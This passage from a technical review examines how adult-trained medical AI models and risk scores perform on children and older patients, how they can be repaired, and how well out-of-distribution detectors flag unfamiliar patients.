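*Detection of Systolic Dysfunction in Pediatric Patients Using an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiogram*, a 2023 conference abstract by Anjewierden, O'Sullivan and colleagues, offers a more useful comparison because it reports results for an adult-trained and a child-trained model on young patients from the same hospital. The study used ECGs and heart scans from 10,214 children at the Mayo Clinic. For an ejection fraction of 50% or less, the adult-trained model had an AUROC of 0.86 and the child-trained model had 0.89. The confidence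 intervals overlap, and Mayo Clinic gives 0.88 for the child-trained model in the version published in 2024, so training on children may have raised the AUROC by as little as 0.02.

A model trained on children's data can still produce mostly false alarms. One of Anjewierden and colleagues' models, which flagged a very weak left ventricle or a weak right one, had a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 82%, but a PPV of only 20%.

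Results also vary within childhood. *Early Diagnosis of Cardiovascular Diseases in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* describes an ECG model for hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a thickening of the heart muscle. Its AUROC was 0.93 in children under five and 0.99 at ages 15 to 18. Candemir and colleagues also found worse performance in young children when they outlined lungs, but the drop was much larger.

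### Vital signs in intensive care

Devadiga and colleagues studied whether a model trained on readings taken every few minutes would work in hospitals that record them every hour. Their supplement also includes a test across ages. They hid 15% of a patient's readings and trained a model to fill them in, first with data from 984 stays in a children's intensive-care unit in New Delhi and then with data from American adults.

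With readings every five minutes, the child-trained model filled about 87% of the gaps correctly on adults, roughly the same as the adult-trained model. The adult-trained model filled only 74% correctly on children. With hourly readings, it scored 67% on adults and 50% on children.

Differences in the training data could produce this asymmetry. A children's unit treats teenagers whose heart rates and blood pressures are close to an adult's, but an adult unit has no patients for whom a newborn's fast pulse and low blood pressure are normal.

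The 13-point difference between adults and children probably overstates the effect of training on the wrong age group. Even the model trained on children filled only 79% of the gaps in children's heart rates. If the 74% also refers to heart rate, as the matching adult figures suggest, training on adults accounts for about five of the 13 points, and the other eight reflect how much harder children's readings are to predict.

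A model could fill gaps well without being able to predict which patients will get worse. Devadiga and colleagues also used the trained models to predict shock eight hours ahead, with an AUROC of 0.87 in both children and adults. But they fitted a separate predictor for each age group, so this result doesn't show how well the adult predictor would work on children.

### Health-record models trained on adults

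A newer type of health-record model learns in two stages. It first learns general patterns from records without outcome labels, for example by predicting which diagnoses, drugs and tests come next. Developers then add a simple predictor to the model for each outcome. The first stage needs many records, which children's hospitals, unlike adult hospitals, often lack.

*Self-supervised machine learning using adult inpatient data produces effective models* (Lemmon, Guo and colleagues, 2023) compared a self-supervised model trained on adults in hospital with logistic regression models trained on children in hospital, which used counts of the items in each child's record. The researchers trained on admissions from 2008 to 2019 and tested on children admitted between January 2021 and August 2022. Averaged over 11 outcomes, the AUROC was 0.902 for the adult-trained model and 0.868 for the child-trained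 models, a difference of 0.034 (95% confidence interval 0.014 to 0.057).

Lemmon and colleagues conclude that hospitals may be able to use such models on children without costly retraining. That is a reasonable reading for a hospital choosing between these two options. But the comparison doesn't show that the age difference did no harm, because it changed both the type of model and the age of the training patients. If the newer type of model would have scored 0.93 when trained on children, then training it on adults lowered its score by nearly three points, and the advantage of the better method hid the loss.

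An average over 11 outcomes can also hide a failure on one of them. Since the main measure was AUROC, the result doesn't show that the predicted risks were accurate.

The test covered children older than 28 days, so it too excluded newborns. Their records could affect how this type of model performs, because a newborn has almost no medical history and some relevant information, such as an infection during pregnancy, may be in the mother's record.

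Strutz, Sanchez-Pinto and colleagues (2025) used children's admissions at three hospitals to develop a new model for general deterioration, where a patient on an ordinary ward becomes dangerously ill. Training on children avoids the age difference, but the model's results can't show how an adult alert, such as the widely used sepsis model from the records company Epic, would perform on a children's ward. Studies that use intensive-care mortality models to test out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors don't show this either, unless they also report the models' accuracy in children.

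### Ranking and risk in older patients

Distribution shift also occurs between middle age and old age. Karabayir and Akbilgic describe an ECG model that predicts whether a person will develop heart failure within ten years. Its training data came from a US study whose participants averaged 54 years old, and 6% of them developed heart failure. The model's AUROC was 0.76 on held-out participants from that study and 0.77 on hospital patients in Tennessee, who averaged 64. Between the same two groups, the AUROCs of two older scores based on risk factors such as blood pressure and diabetes fell from 0.78 to 0.72 and from 0.80 to 0.71.

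Karabayir and Akbilgic consider this strong evidence that the ECG model carries over to new patients, and it is strong evidence that the model can still rank them by risk. But 26% of the hospital patients developed heart failure, more than four times the share in the training study. If only the prevalence had changed, a patient with a predicted risk of 20% would have a true risk of about 58%. The model would therefore need recalibration before a doctor could use its percentages, even though its AUROC had hardly changed.

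The predictions would be too low for patients who need an ECG in hospital, because they are sicker than study volunteers. In older people living at home, cardiovascular scores more often predict too high a risk.

### Why other deaths make risk scores too high

A ten-year cardiovascular score estimates the chance of a heart attack, a stroke or a death from heart disease. An 80-year-old may die of cancer or pneumonia before any of these can happen. Statisticians call these other deaths competing risks.

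Many older methods treat a person who dies of cancer like one who drops out of the study. They assume that the person would have had heart attacks at the same rate as everyone else. The result is an estimate of what the risk of a heart attack would be if nobody died of anything else.

Suppose cardiovascular events occur at a constant rate *a* per year and other deaths at a rate *b*. Over ten years, the two calculations are:

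risk ignoring other deaths = 1 − e^(−10a)

actual risk = [a / (a + b)] × [1 − e^(−10(a + b))]

With *a* at 1.5% a year, the first formula gives a risk of 13.9% at any age. If other deaths occur at 0.3% a year, as they might in middle age, the actual risk is 13.7%, so the error hardly matters. If they occur at 5% a year, the actual risk is 11.0%, so the score is about a quarter too high.

*Managing Hypercholesterolemia in Adults Older Than 75 years*, a 2025 US expert consensus, lists the Pooled Cohort Equations among the scores that don't adjust for competing risks, such as death from another cause. Doctors in the United States have used these equations to decide who should take cholesterol-lowering drugs. The equations cover ages 40 to 79, but few of the people whose data were used to build them were over 70. The lack of adjustment and the shortage of data are therefore both worst at the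 top of the age range.

### A separate score for people over 70

European guidelines use two scores to estimate the ten-year risk of a first cardiovascular event. According to *Beyond SCORE2*, a 2026 review, SCORE2 covers ages 40 to 69 and SCORE2-OP (for "older persons") covers ages 70 to 89. The earlier generation had a similar split at age 65. In *Performance of risk prediction scores for cardiovascular mortality in older persons*, Piccininni, Rohmann and colleagues (2020) tested in Berlin the earlier version for older people.

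A single formula with age as an input would have to apply relationships found in middle age to old age. High cholesterol and smoking generally raise a person's relative risk less at 80 than at 50, partly because many of the people most vulnerable to them have already died. Deaths from other causes are also far more common at 80, so even a score that adjusts for these competing deaths would misestimate risk if it assumed the death rates of middle age. A separate model fitted to older people can estimate both the relative risks and the rate of competing deaths from their own data.

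The separate model, SCORE2-OP, is based on much less data than SCORE2. It draws on data from 28,503 people aged 65 or over, all from Norway, while SCORE2 draws on data from 677,684 people in dozens of European studies.

*SCORE2‐Older Persons (SCORE2‐OP)*, published in 2025, tested this cardiovascular risk score on 4,626 people in France with an average age of 76. Over ten years, 16.6% of them died of causes other than cardiovascular disease, so these competing deaths outnumbered cardiovascular events. The score predicted a cardiovascular risk of 14.04%, but the observed risk was 10.55% after adjustment for competing deaths. The paper reports this as a 25% overestimation because the observed risk was 25% below the prediction, but relative to the observed risk, the prediction was a third too high. If a doctor offered treatment at a risk of 12%, the average participant would qualify on the predicted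 risk but not on the observed one.

Competing deaths probably don't explain this remaining error. If they did, the overestimation should be larger in men, who died of other causes almost twice as often as women (23.3% versus 12.6%), but it was 17% in men and 32% in women.

Differences between the countries seem a more likely cause. The French participants took cholesterol-lowering drugs more often than the Norwegians, and a single cholesterol reading may not fully reflect the benefit of treatment. A score built for the right age group can therefore still need recalibration for a new population. The French test also provides little evidence about the oldest people the score covers, since few participants could have been over 85 at the start.

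## Experiments that isolate the effect of age and test repairs

In the French test of SCORE2-OP, the country changed along with the patients, and in most of the imaging tests, the hospital changed along with the age group. To measure how much of a fall in accuracy comes from age, researchers have to vary age and keep everything else as constant as they can.

### Heart size in healthy children

The heart-size experiment by Erdman and colleagues, in which false alarms were more common in younger healthy children, isolates the effect of age fairly well. They trained one model on each of four mostly adult chest X-ray collections: VinDr-CXR from Hanoi, PadChest from Spain, and two from the United States, one from the National Institutes of Health and one from Stanford. The Vietnamese children in the test were aged 0 to 10.

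Some models raise more false alarms than others at any age, so the researchers put the models' false-positive rates on a common scale before comparing them with age. The correlation between age and the rescaled rate was −0.93, where −1 would be a perfectly straight downward line. False-positive rates therefore fell quite regularly with age, but the correlation doesn't measure how steeply. A model whose rate fell from 12% in infants to 2% in ten-year-olds could give the same correlation as one whose rate fell from 80% to 10%.

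In healthy adults, the models' false alarms showed no consistent trend with age. Unfamiliar equipment probably does not explain the trend in children either, since the model trained on films from Hanoi made the same kind of error as the models trained on Spanish and American films.

Children's films often have less contrast because radiographers use a lower dose of radiation. Erdman and colleagues tested whether this explained the high false-positive rate in younger children. They used histogram matching, which adjusts the brightness of an image until its mix of light and dark matches that of a reference image. The rate stayed high. We would expect this if the models were reacting to the width of the heart relative to the chest, because histogram matching doesn't change that ratio.

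The child's position could still matter, since the heart looks larger on films of patients lying down. Erdman and colleagues say that all the children's films were taken with the beam entering from the back, which usually means the patient was upright. That would rule out position as the cause, but newborns are not usually X-rayed this way.

### Foundation models on children's films

In *From Adults to Children*, Inácio, Proença and Neves (2026) tested whether newer models handle the change from adults to children better. They compared six foundation models, which developers pretrain on very large image collections and then adapt to particular tasks, with two conventional neural networks. They adapted all eight using only adult films from VinDr-CXR, 11,894 for training and 2,974 for choosing the best version of each. They then tested them on other adult films from VinDr-CXR and on children's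 films from PediCXR, which seems to be a later name for the collection that Erdman and colleagues used.

The researchers adapted each model in three ways. In linear probing, they froze the pretrained model and trained only a final layer that converts its image features into scores for five labels, such as pneumonia and tuberculosis. For RAD-DINO, one of the foundation models, that layer has about 3,800 parameters, compared with 87 million in the whole model. In partial fine-tuning, they also trained the model's last block, which has about 7 million parameters in RAD-DINO. In full fine-tuning, they trained the whole model. The table gives the mean AUROC over the eight models.

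| Depth of adaptation | Adults | Children | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 0.824 | 0.607 | 21.7 |
| Partial fine-tuning | 0.842 | 0.658 | 18.4 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.862 | 0.690 | 17.2 |

Every model lost at least 10 points at every depth. Surprisingly, more training on adults helped more in children (8 points on average) than in adults (4 points), but not every model improved in children. The five models that scored below 0.60 in children with linear probing all did better after full fine-tuning, while the three that started at about 0.75 or higher got slightly worse. Perhaps further training on adults replaced some general features with ones that work only in adults.

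RAD-DINO, which was pretrained on chest X-rays, was the most stable, with an AUROC in children of 0.79, 0.80 and 0.79 at the three depths. DINOv2 has the same architecture and size but was pretrained on everyday images, and it scored only 0.57 in children with linear probing. The comparison suggests that pretraining on chest X-rays helps, although the two models' pretraining methods also differ. Inácio and colleagues excluded children's X-rays only from the adaptation stage, so a model's pretraining data may have included some.

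BioViL-T, which was also trained on chest X-rays, had the largest drop in performance. With linear probing, its AUROC was 0.807 in adults and 0.392 in children. The score in children is worse than guessing, but it is an average over five labels. Inácio and colleagues warn that some labels have few positive cases in children, so one or two rare diseases may have lowered the average. BioViL-T's adult score did not predict this failure. DenseNet-121, a conventional network, scored lower than BioViL-T in adults (0.776), but its AUROC dropped only half as much in children.

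Inácio and colleagues also caution that age and dataset change together in their benchmark, so they can't separate the effect of age from other differences, such as how each hospital takes its films. Labelling also differed, with three radiologists reading each adult training film and only one reading each child's film. A disease counted as present in an adult training film if any of the three reported it. The researchers dropped eight of the 15 labels in PediCXR because VinDr-CXR has no equivalent. A child's film with one of those diseases therefore seems to count as negative for "other diseases", even though a radiologist might well have used that label for an adult with the same disease. Some of the 17-to-22-point gap may come from this mismatch.

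### Skewing ages within one collection

Drawing the training and test patients from the same collection removes most of these differences. In *Robust Mitigation of Age-Dependent Confounding Effects via Sample-Difficulty Decorrelation*, Kurian, Caquilpan Parra and colleagues (2026) did this with two large American collections. They trained models to detect an enlarged heart in MIMIC and pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) in CheXpert.

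They first divided the patients so that nobody appeared in both training and testing. They then rescaled age to a number z, from 0 for the youngest to 1 for the oldest, and sampled films with these weights:

training weight ∝ e^(γ(z − b₁))

test weight ∝ e^(−γ(z − b₂))

The constants b₁ and b₂ are the 25th and 75th percentiles of age. They scale every patient's weight by the same factor, so they don't affect who is more likely to be chosen. The strength of the shift depends on γ. At γ = 0, the training and test sets have the same spread of ages. At γ = 4, a patient at one end of the age range is about 55 times as likely to enter the training set as one from the same collection at the other end, and at γ = 8, about 3,000 times as likely. The test set is skewed the opposite way.

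According to the paper's text, the training patients become younger and the test patients older as γ rises. The printed formula does the reverse, because e^(γz) is largest for the oldest patients. This is probably a sign error. The results still show what happens as training and test ages move apart, but there is some doubt about which group was older.

On MIMIC, the AUROC of Kurian and colleagues' own training method fell from 0.790 with no shift to 0.765 at a shift strength of γ = 4 and 0.760 at γ = 8. A very strong skew in age therefore lowered AUROC by three points, far less than the gaps in the children's benchmark. Age differences may still explain some of the rest of those gaps, along with differences in hospitals and labels, because a newborn's chest differs from an adult's much more than a 30-year-old's differs from an 80-year-old's. Part of the three-point drop may also come from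 age becoming a less useful clue, rather than from worse reading of the films. Enlarged hearts are more common in older people, so a model can gain from recognising signs of age, and that gain shrinks when most of the test patients are of similar age.

Kurian and colleagues also estimated how the odds of an alarm change with age among patients with the same diagnosis, averaging separate estimates for ill and healthy patients. With ordinary training on MIMIC, the odds changed by 32% per decade. Alarms were more common in older patients, so the odds of an alarm would be about three times as high for an 80-year-old as for a 40-year-old with the same diagnosis. Such a model would raise too many false alarms in older patients and miss too much disease in younger ones.

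The figure hardly changed with the strength of the shift (32.2% at γ = 0 and 32.3% at γ = 8). On CheXpert it was about 18% throughout. So an older patient can get a less reliable answer even when the training data have the same spread of ages as the hospital's patients, probably because the model has learned to treat signs of age as evidence of disease.

After one pass through the training films, Kurian and colleagues' remedy measures how far each prediction is from the correct answer and fits a straight line relating this error to age, separately for ill and healthy patients. For the rest of training, it penalises the model for any slope in those lines. On MIMIC, this reduced the change in odds per decade to 18% with no shift and 23% with the strongest shift, and lowered AUROC by an average of 0.3 points. A method that tries to remove all information about age from the model did nearly as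 well with no shift (22%), but no better than ordinary training at γ = 8 (32%). Representing every age equally in each training batch did worse than ordinary training at γ = 8 (38%).

The comparison favours the new method because it uses a measure of straight-line trends, which the method penalises. A model could do well on that measure and still fail in a narrow age group, such as the children under about three in whom Lunit's software failed. A flatter trend could also come from missing more disease in older patients, and Kurian and colleagues don't report sensitivity by age band.

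### Matching the repair to the shift

Methods for repairing an adult-trained model for use in children differ in the data they require and the kind of shift they can correct.

| Repair | Data needed from children | What it can correct |
|---|---|---|
| Moving the operating point | Labelled cases, including enough with the disease | A badly placed cut-off, whether prevalence shift or another shift caused it, if the ranking is still good |
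| Retraining or fine-tuning on children | Labelled cases of the right ages | Covariate shift and concept shift |
| Training on adults and children together | Labelled cases of the right ages | Covariate shift, and concept shift if the model can tell the ages apart |
| Adapting with unlabelled images | Images only | Covariate shift |

Under concept shift, training on both groups works only if the input shows which group's rule applies. A chest film provides this information because it shows the child's size and thymus, but a heart-to-chest ratio alone is not enough.

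### Moving the operating point

In *Optimizing adult-oriented artificial intelligence for pediatric chest radiographs by adjusting operating points* (2024), Shin, Han and colleagues studied the Lunit software again, using 7,357 films of patients under 19. They chose new cut-offs using 4,727 films from March to August 2021 and checked them on 2,630 from September to November.

The software's AUROC on the first set was at least 0.97 for each of four findings. For pneumothorax in children aged two and under, the AUROC was 0.978, but at the adult cut-off of 15 the software detected only half of the cases. It generally scored films with pneumothorax higher than films without it, but many of those higher scores were still below 15. Lowering the cut-off to 3 raised sensitivity on the same films to 100% and reduced specificity from 99.8% to 94.3%.

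On the later films, the new cut-off raised sensitivity only from 40% to 60%. (Laborie and colleagues give the improvement as 50% to 60%, which compares the old cut-off on the first set with the new one on the second.) These percentages and the overall results imply that the later set had only five films showing pneumothorax at that age, of which the software found two with the old cut-off and three with the new one. By the same calculation, the new cut-off would have given the hospital roughly 40 more false alarms along with the one extra detection.

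A sensitivity of three out of five is compatible with a true value from about 15% to 95%, so the result is weak evidence about whether the new cut-off works. The first set seems to have had only about eight cases at that age, so a single film with an unusually low score could have determined the choice of 3 as the cut-off.

The best cut-off also varied by finding. In the first set as a whole, it was 11 for pneumothorax, 14 for consolidation, 15 for nodules and 6 for fluid around the lungs. Agarwal and colleagues raised the same product's cut-off to 44.5 to reduce false alarms across all findings combined, while Shin and colleagues put more weight on not missing disease. A hospital therefore can't expect one "children's setting" to suit every finding and purpose.

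*Threshold optimization in AI chest radiography analysis* offers a possible way around the shortage of cases. The researchers estimated sensitivity on 563 films chosen to include plenty of disease, then counted how many alerts each cut-off would produce on 15,786 routine films. They lowered the cut-off until a further one-point gain in sensitivity would have added more than one point to the alert rate. For fluid around the lungs, this raised sensitivity from 46.8% to 87.2% in outpatients and from 76.3% to 93.5% in inpatients. They didn't compare age groups. Using the method for infants would require a set of infant films that includes enough disease, which several hospitals would probably have to assemble together.

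### Retraining and fine-tuning on children

Moving a cut-off can't fix a model that ranks healthy children above ill ones. Developers can instead train a new model on children's data or fine-tune the adult one, which means continuing its training on that data, usually in small steps so that it keeps most of what it has learned.

In *Automated abnormality classification of chest radiographs using deep convolutional neural networks*, Tang, Tang and colleagues (2020) compared these options for pneumonia, apparently on the Guangzhou films that other researchers used in the tests above. A model trained on adults had an AUROC of 0.916 in children. A model of the same type trained only on children scored 0.975, and the adult model scored 0.985 after fine-tuning on children.

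Some of this gain probably came from learning the Guangzhou hospital's equipment and practices. Another experiment by Tang and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much a change of hospital matters. They took a model trained on adult films from the National Institutes of Health and fine-tuned it on 3,381 films from Indiana. Its AUROC in Indiana was 0.944 both before and after, whereas fine-tuning added seven points in Guangzhou, where the age group changed as well as the hospital. This suggests that age was an important cause, although the Indiana model had a different task (telling normal films from abnormal ones) and both of its sources were American.

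Retraining on data from children can greatly improve models that outline organs. Laborie and colleagues report that Kumar and colleagues' model had Dice scores from 0.78 to 0.97 across all organs and age groups when trained only on children, whereas the adult-trained version scored as low as 0.07 in the youngest. Chatterjee and colleagues found no significant difference between a new child-trained model and TotalSegmentator fine-tuned on children, and both were better than the original adult model for every organ. Dice scores rose most where the adult model had done worst, by 47–66% for the adrenal glands and 79% for the duodenum.

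The benefit depends heavily on age. In children under two, Rajaraman and colleagues' network for outlining lungs scored 0.93 when trained on children and 0.64 to 0.88 when trained on various sets of adult data. In the two older groups, training on adults worked just as well. When Candemir and colleagues adapted their older method to children's lungs, the Dice score rose by 0.49 in the youngest group, 0.09 in the middle group and less than 0.01 in the oldest. A developer with a limited labelling budget should therefore spend it on infants first, at least for this task.

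### Keeping the model's accuracy in adults

Training a model on a new group can make it worse on the old one, because the training changes parameters the model uses for both. This is a problem for a hospital that wants one program for all its patients. In *Generalizing Deep Whole Brain Segmentation for Pediatric and Post-Contrast MRI*, Bermudez, Blaber and colleagues (2019) tested whether keeping adult scans in the training data prevents this decline. They used SLANT, the program that divides a brain scan into regions, with scans of 30 children aged two to four and 45 adults.

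| Final stage of training | Dice score in children | Dice score in adults |
|---|---|---|
| Adults only (the original) | 0.82 | 0.715 |
| Children only | 0.90 | 0.698 |
| Adults and children | 0.89 | 0.704 |

Bermudez and colleagues recommend the mixture, but it recovered only 0.006 of the 0.017 lost in adults and lost about 0.01 in children, which weakens the case for it. Both losses are small compared with the gain in children, so either version would be reasonable.

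Differences in labeling help explain why SLANT scored higher in children than in adults even before retraining. Experts traced the adults' brain regions by hand, while an automatic method drew the children's outlines and an expert corrected them. The same kind of automatic method had produced the labels for SLANT's initial training on 5,111 scans, so the children's reference outlines were closer to what SLANT had first learned to draw. Its higher score in children is therefore not good evidence that it segmented their brains more accurately. Some of the improvement after retraining may also come from learning this expert's style of correction.

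Kumar and colleagues had a better result with mixed training. Laborie and colleagues report that Kumar's mixed model scored 0.79 to 0.97 in children and 0.84 to 0.95 in adults. In each group, these scores did not differ significantly from those of a model trained on that group alone. One model could therefore outline organs on CT in both groups with no measurable loss. This is less certain for finding disease, because all of these experiments tested outlining.

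### Adapting with unlabelled images

Hospitals have many unlabelled X-rays of children. In unsupervised adaptation, a model is trained on these along with labelled adult X-rays. In a common approach, a second network is trained to predict from the model's internal features whether an X-ray came from an adult or a child. The model is trained to make that prediction impossible while still diagnosing the adults correctly. If this succeeds, what the model learned from the adults' labels may carry over to the children.

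Inácio and colleagues cite an adversarial method of this kind, TUNA-Net, from Tang and colleagues' group. It raised the AUROC in children from 0.893 to 0.963 without using labels for the children. That is close to the 0.975 the same group obtained by training on labelled data from children, although the two studies may have used different test films.

In Ben-David and colleagues' bound, this approach reduces D, the distance between the two groups' inputs, but it can't measure or control λ, which depends on the children's diagnoses. Pneumonia makes part of the lung look denser at any age, so matching the films may be enough. But a heart that is normal for a newborn can have the same relative width as an enlarged adult heart, so matching could increase errors by teaching the model to treat the two alike. Histogram matching, a much simpler adjustment that also uses no labels, did not correct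 this error in Erdman and colleagues' experiment.

Adaptation can also fail when prevalence differs between the groups. Suppose 20% of adults and 2% of children have a disease, and the model is right about every adult. If adaptation makes the two groups' feature distributions identical, the model will also flag 20% of children. Only 2 in every 100 children have the disease, so at least 18 of the 20 flagged would be false alarms. A hospital can't detect this failure from the unlabelled films, so it would still need labelled films from children to check the adapted model before using it.

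## Benchmarks of detectors for unfamiliar patients

A hospital that can't collect labelled films from every age group may want a warning when a patient is unlike those in a model's training data. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector can provide this warning without needing a diagnosis. It turns each patient's data into a novelty score and flags the patient if the score passes a threshold. To test a detector, researchers mix familiar patients with unfamiliar ones and calculate a detection AUROC, the chance that a random unfamiliar patient has a higher novelty score than a random familiar one. The clinical model has its own AUROC for predicting disease or death, which can be very different from the detection AUROC.

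### Four ways to score unfamiliarity

The simplest detector uses only the clinical model's output. A classifier's last step, the softmax, converts its raw scores into probabilities that add up to one. The detector takes the largest of them:

y_max = max over c of p(y = c | x)

A low y_max, the highest probability the model assigns to any outcome, counts as a sign that a patient is unfamiliar, on the theory that a model spreads its probability more evenly in unfamiliar cases. For a yes-or-no outcome such as death, though, y_max only measures how far the predicted risk is from 50%. A patient with a 2% risk has a y_max of 0.98 and is treated as familiar. A patient with a 45% risk has a y_max of 0.55 and looks unfamiliar, even if the training data contain thousands of similar patients.

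Hong, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis*, warn against equating uncertainty with unfamiliarity. A model can be uncertain about a faint, ambiguous shadow on an ordinary adult's film, and more training films would not remove that uncertainty.

Disagreement within an ensemble gets closer to unfamiliarity. The developer trains several copies of a model from different random starting points and compares their predictions. The copies should agree where the training data settle the answer and may diverge elsewhere. One measure of disagreement used by Ulmer and colleagues is mutual information:

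disagreement = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

H is entropy, which for a yes-or-no outcome is 1 bit at a probability of 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. If five networks all predict 50%, both terms equal 1 bit, so the disagreement is zero even though each prediction is uncertain. If they predict 10%, 10%, 50%, 90% and 90%, the average is also 50%, but the disagreement is about 0.42 bits.

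The Mahalanobis distance compares a patient with the training patients directly. Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023), in *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*, set out the calculation for images. The network converts an image into a list of features, z. For each class c, such as "fluid" or "no fluid", the developer calculates the average features of the training images, μ_c, and their covariance matrix, Σ_c, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. The novelty score is the distance to the nearest class:

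D(x) = min over c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ_c⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

Suppose the only features are height and weight, measured in standard deviations from the adult average, with a correlation of 0.8. Someone 1.5 standard deviations taller and 1.5 heavier than average scores 2.5. Someone equally tall but 1.5 standard deviations lighter than average scores 22.5. The second score is higher because that combination of height and weight is rare, even though neither measurement is unusual alone.

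The last method, reconstruction error, doesn't need the clinical model. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses a patient's data into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the original from them. Ulmer and colleagues' version compressed 588 values into 15. The network learns the patterns common among the training patients, so it should rebuild an unusual patient's data badly, and the size of the error is the novelty score. The method will miss unfamiliar patients whose data follow the same patterns.

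### Newborns and a model for adult intensive care

Ulmer and colleagues tested most of these methods in 2020, though not the Mahalanobis distance. They trained models to predict death in hospital using 14 measurements from the first 48 hours of intensive care. These included heart rate, blood pressure and blood pH, but not age. The records came from two datasets, MIMIC-III (21,139 stays at a Boston hospital) and eICU (38,072 stays at hospitals across the United States). The researchers kept one patient group at a time out of training, then checked whether its members had higher novelty scores than ordinary test patients.

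The detectors reliably picked out only the newborns. The other groups included women, men, Black and white patients, patients with planned or emergency admissions, and people with kidney failure or epilepsy.

Ulmer and colleagues say that they kept only patients aged 18 or over, yet their study includes newborns. The newborns probably came from the patients removed by the age filter, because planned and emergency admissions already add up to 100% of the training set, and the newborns are an extra group equal to 14.6% of it. If so, the study tested adult-trained models on newborns, but only in MIMIC-III, since eICU had too few.

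Ulmer and colleagues point out that newborns differed significantly from the training patients on 70% of the 588 values. That can't fully explain why the detectors caught the newborns, because planned admissions in eICU differed on 81% of the values and the detectors still missed them. With tens of thousands of patients, even a tiny difference is statistically significant, so the percentage is a poor guide to how much two groups overlap.

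The detectors may also have detected differences in how staff keep records. The 588 values include how many times staff took each measurement, and four of the 14 measurements are scores from a coma scale that nurses probably chart differently for newborns. Flagging newborns is therefore weak evidence that the same detectors would flag a two-year-old, whose measurements and charts are closer to an adult's.

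### Younger adults and a model for the over-70s

*Unmasking the Chameleons* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná, 2023) was a larger comparison that tested 24 detectors on 54,826 patients from eICU and 18,180 from MIMIC-IV, a newer release of the Boston records. All the patients were adults. In the age test, detectors fitted to patients over 70 had to pick out younger ones. This was a near-OOD test because the difference between the groups is small. A far-OOD test used patients from the other database as the unfamiliar group.

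The table gives the results for the autoencoder. The last column shows how many familiar patients it flags when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones.

| Familiar patients | Unfamiliar patients | Detection AUROC | Familiar patients flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| eICU, over 70 | Younger adults | 0.500 | 94.3% |
| MIMIC-IV, over 70 | Younger adults | 0.568 | 90.7% |
| eICU, white | Other ethnic groups | 0.551 | 93.3% |
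| MIMIC-IV, heart unit | Other intensive-care units | 0.794 | 72.7% |
| eICU | MIMIC-IV | 0.965 | 17.5% |
| MIMIC-IV | eICU | 0.998 | 0.2% |

No other detector did much better on age. The highest detection AUROC was 0.517 in eICU and 0.570 in MIMIC-IV.

Suppose a hospital receives 1,000 patients over 70 and 100 younger adults, and wants to detect 95 of the younger adults as unfamiliar. With the eICU autoencoder, it would also flag 943 of the older patients. Only 9% of the flagged patients would be younger adults, the same as their share of all the patients, so flagging people at random would work as well. If the 100 unfamiliar patients came from another database instead, the autoencoder would flag 175 familiar patients in eICU, and 35% of its flags would be correct. In MIMIC-IV, it would flag 2 familiar patients, and 98% of its flags would be correct.

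A hospital could choose a stricter threshold that falsely flags, say, 5% of familiar patients. It should then expect a detector with an AUROC of 0.5 to catch only about 5% of the younger adults.

Azizmalayeri and colleagues suggest that the poor near-OOD results may be due to overlap between the patient groups' data. A 68-year-old and a 72-year-old in intensive care can easily have the same pulse, blood pressure and blood pH, and no detector can separate patients whose data are the same. The results therefore don't necessarily mean that the detectors are badly designed.

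But their list of inputs includes age, and a simple rule that checked it would have separated the two groups perfectly. If the researchers left age in for this test, it was one of 593 inputs in eICU, and a large error on one input hardly changes an autoencoder's total error. So a hospital that knows a patient's age should check it directly and use a detector for differences it can't list in advance.

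Azizmalayeri and colleagues motivate their test with the example of a model built on mostly young people and then used on the elderly, but their experiment goes from old to young. Very old patients might be easier or harder to detect than the younger ones tested. We also can't infer anything about children from the result, since the study included none.

The far out-of-distribution (far-OOD) results look excellent, but they may partly reflect differences in equipment and record-keeping between databases. The detectors had to recognise data from a different database, which is easier than recognising a different kind of patient if, for example, one database records blood pressure twice as often as the other.

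### When stranger data look more familiar

Some detectors did far worse than chance. Azizmalayeri and colleagues used maximum softmax probability to detect patients from the other database, and its AUROC was 0.134 with a simple neural network trained on MIMIC-IV. The network's predictions were usually more certain for the unfamiliar patients than for the familiar ones.

Ulmer and colleagues had found the same problem by corrupting the data. They multiplied one variable by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 across the whole test set, as a faulty sensor or a typing error might. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues repeated the test on eICU, the detection AUROC of the simple network's softmax score fell from 0.41 at a factor of 10 to 0.14 at a factor of 1,000, while the autoencoder's rose from 0.81 to 0.90.

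This happens because training gives such a network a boundary between patients who died and patients who survived. The further a patient is from that boundary, the more certain the prediction usually becomes, whether or not any training patients are nearby. A newborn's heart rate could therefore push a prediction towards certainty. Ensembles help only a little, because the copies tend to be certain in the same distant regions. Azizmalayeri and colleagues found that a transformer, a newer type of network, was less prone to this. On the corrupted data, the softmax score rose from 0.51 to 0.71 with the transformer.

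No method has been best in every test. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Applications* (2021), Zadorozhny, Thoral and colleagues tested detectors on intensive-care patients in Amsterdam. One was a normalizing flow, which learns to transform the training data into a bell curve and flags patients who fall far from its centre. Its detection AUROC for patients with COVID-19 was above 0.90, while autoencoders scored above 0.70. In Azizmalayeri and colleagues' study, a normalizing flow scored 0.318 on patients from other units in the Boston hospital.

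A hospital therefore has to test a detector on its own patients, and Zadorozhny and colleagues suggest an easy way to find a test group. Developers usually exclude some patients from the training data, for instance because of their age. The developer of an adult model can check whether the detector flags the excluded children.

The methods in the 2020 and 2023 benchmarks are now dated, but researchers still use the benchmarks. *Advancing Out-of-Distribution Detection via Local Neuroplasticity* (2025) tests a new detector on Azizmalayeri and colleagues' patient groups, including the split at age 70. *CCD* (2026) proposes a detector for tabular foundation models, networks pretrained on tables of data, and cites the 2025 journal version of the benchmark. A newer detector may well outperform the autoencoder, but it can't remove the overlap between patients in their sixties and seventies.

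### Wrong body parts and unseen patient groups

Hong and colleagues give a child's chest X-ray as an example of an out-of-distribution input for a model trained on adults. They class it as a change of cohort, distinct from a change of body part. Imaging evidence suggests that an unseen cohort is much harder to detect than a wrong body part.

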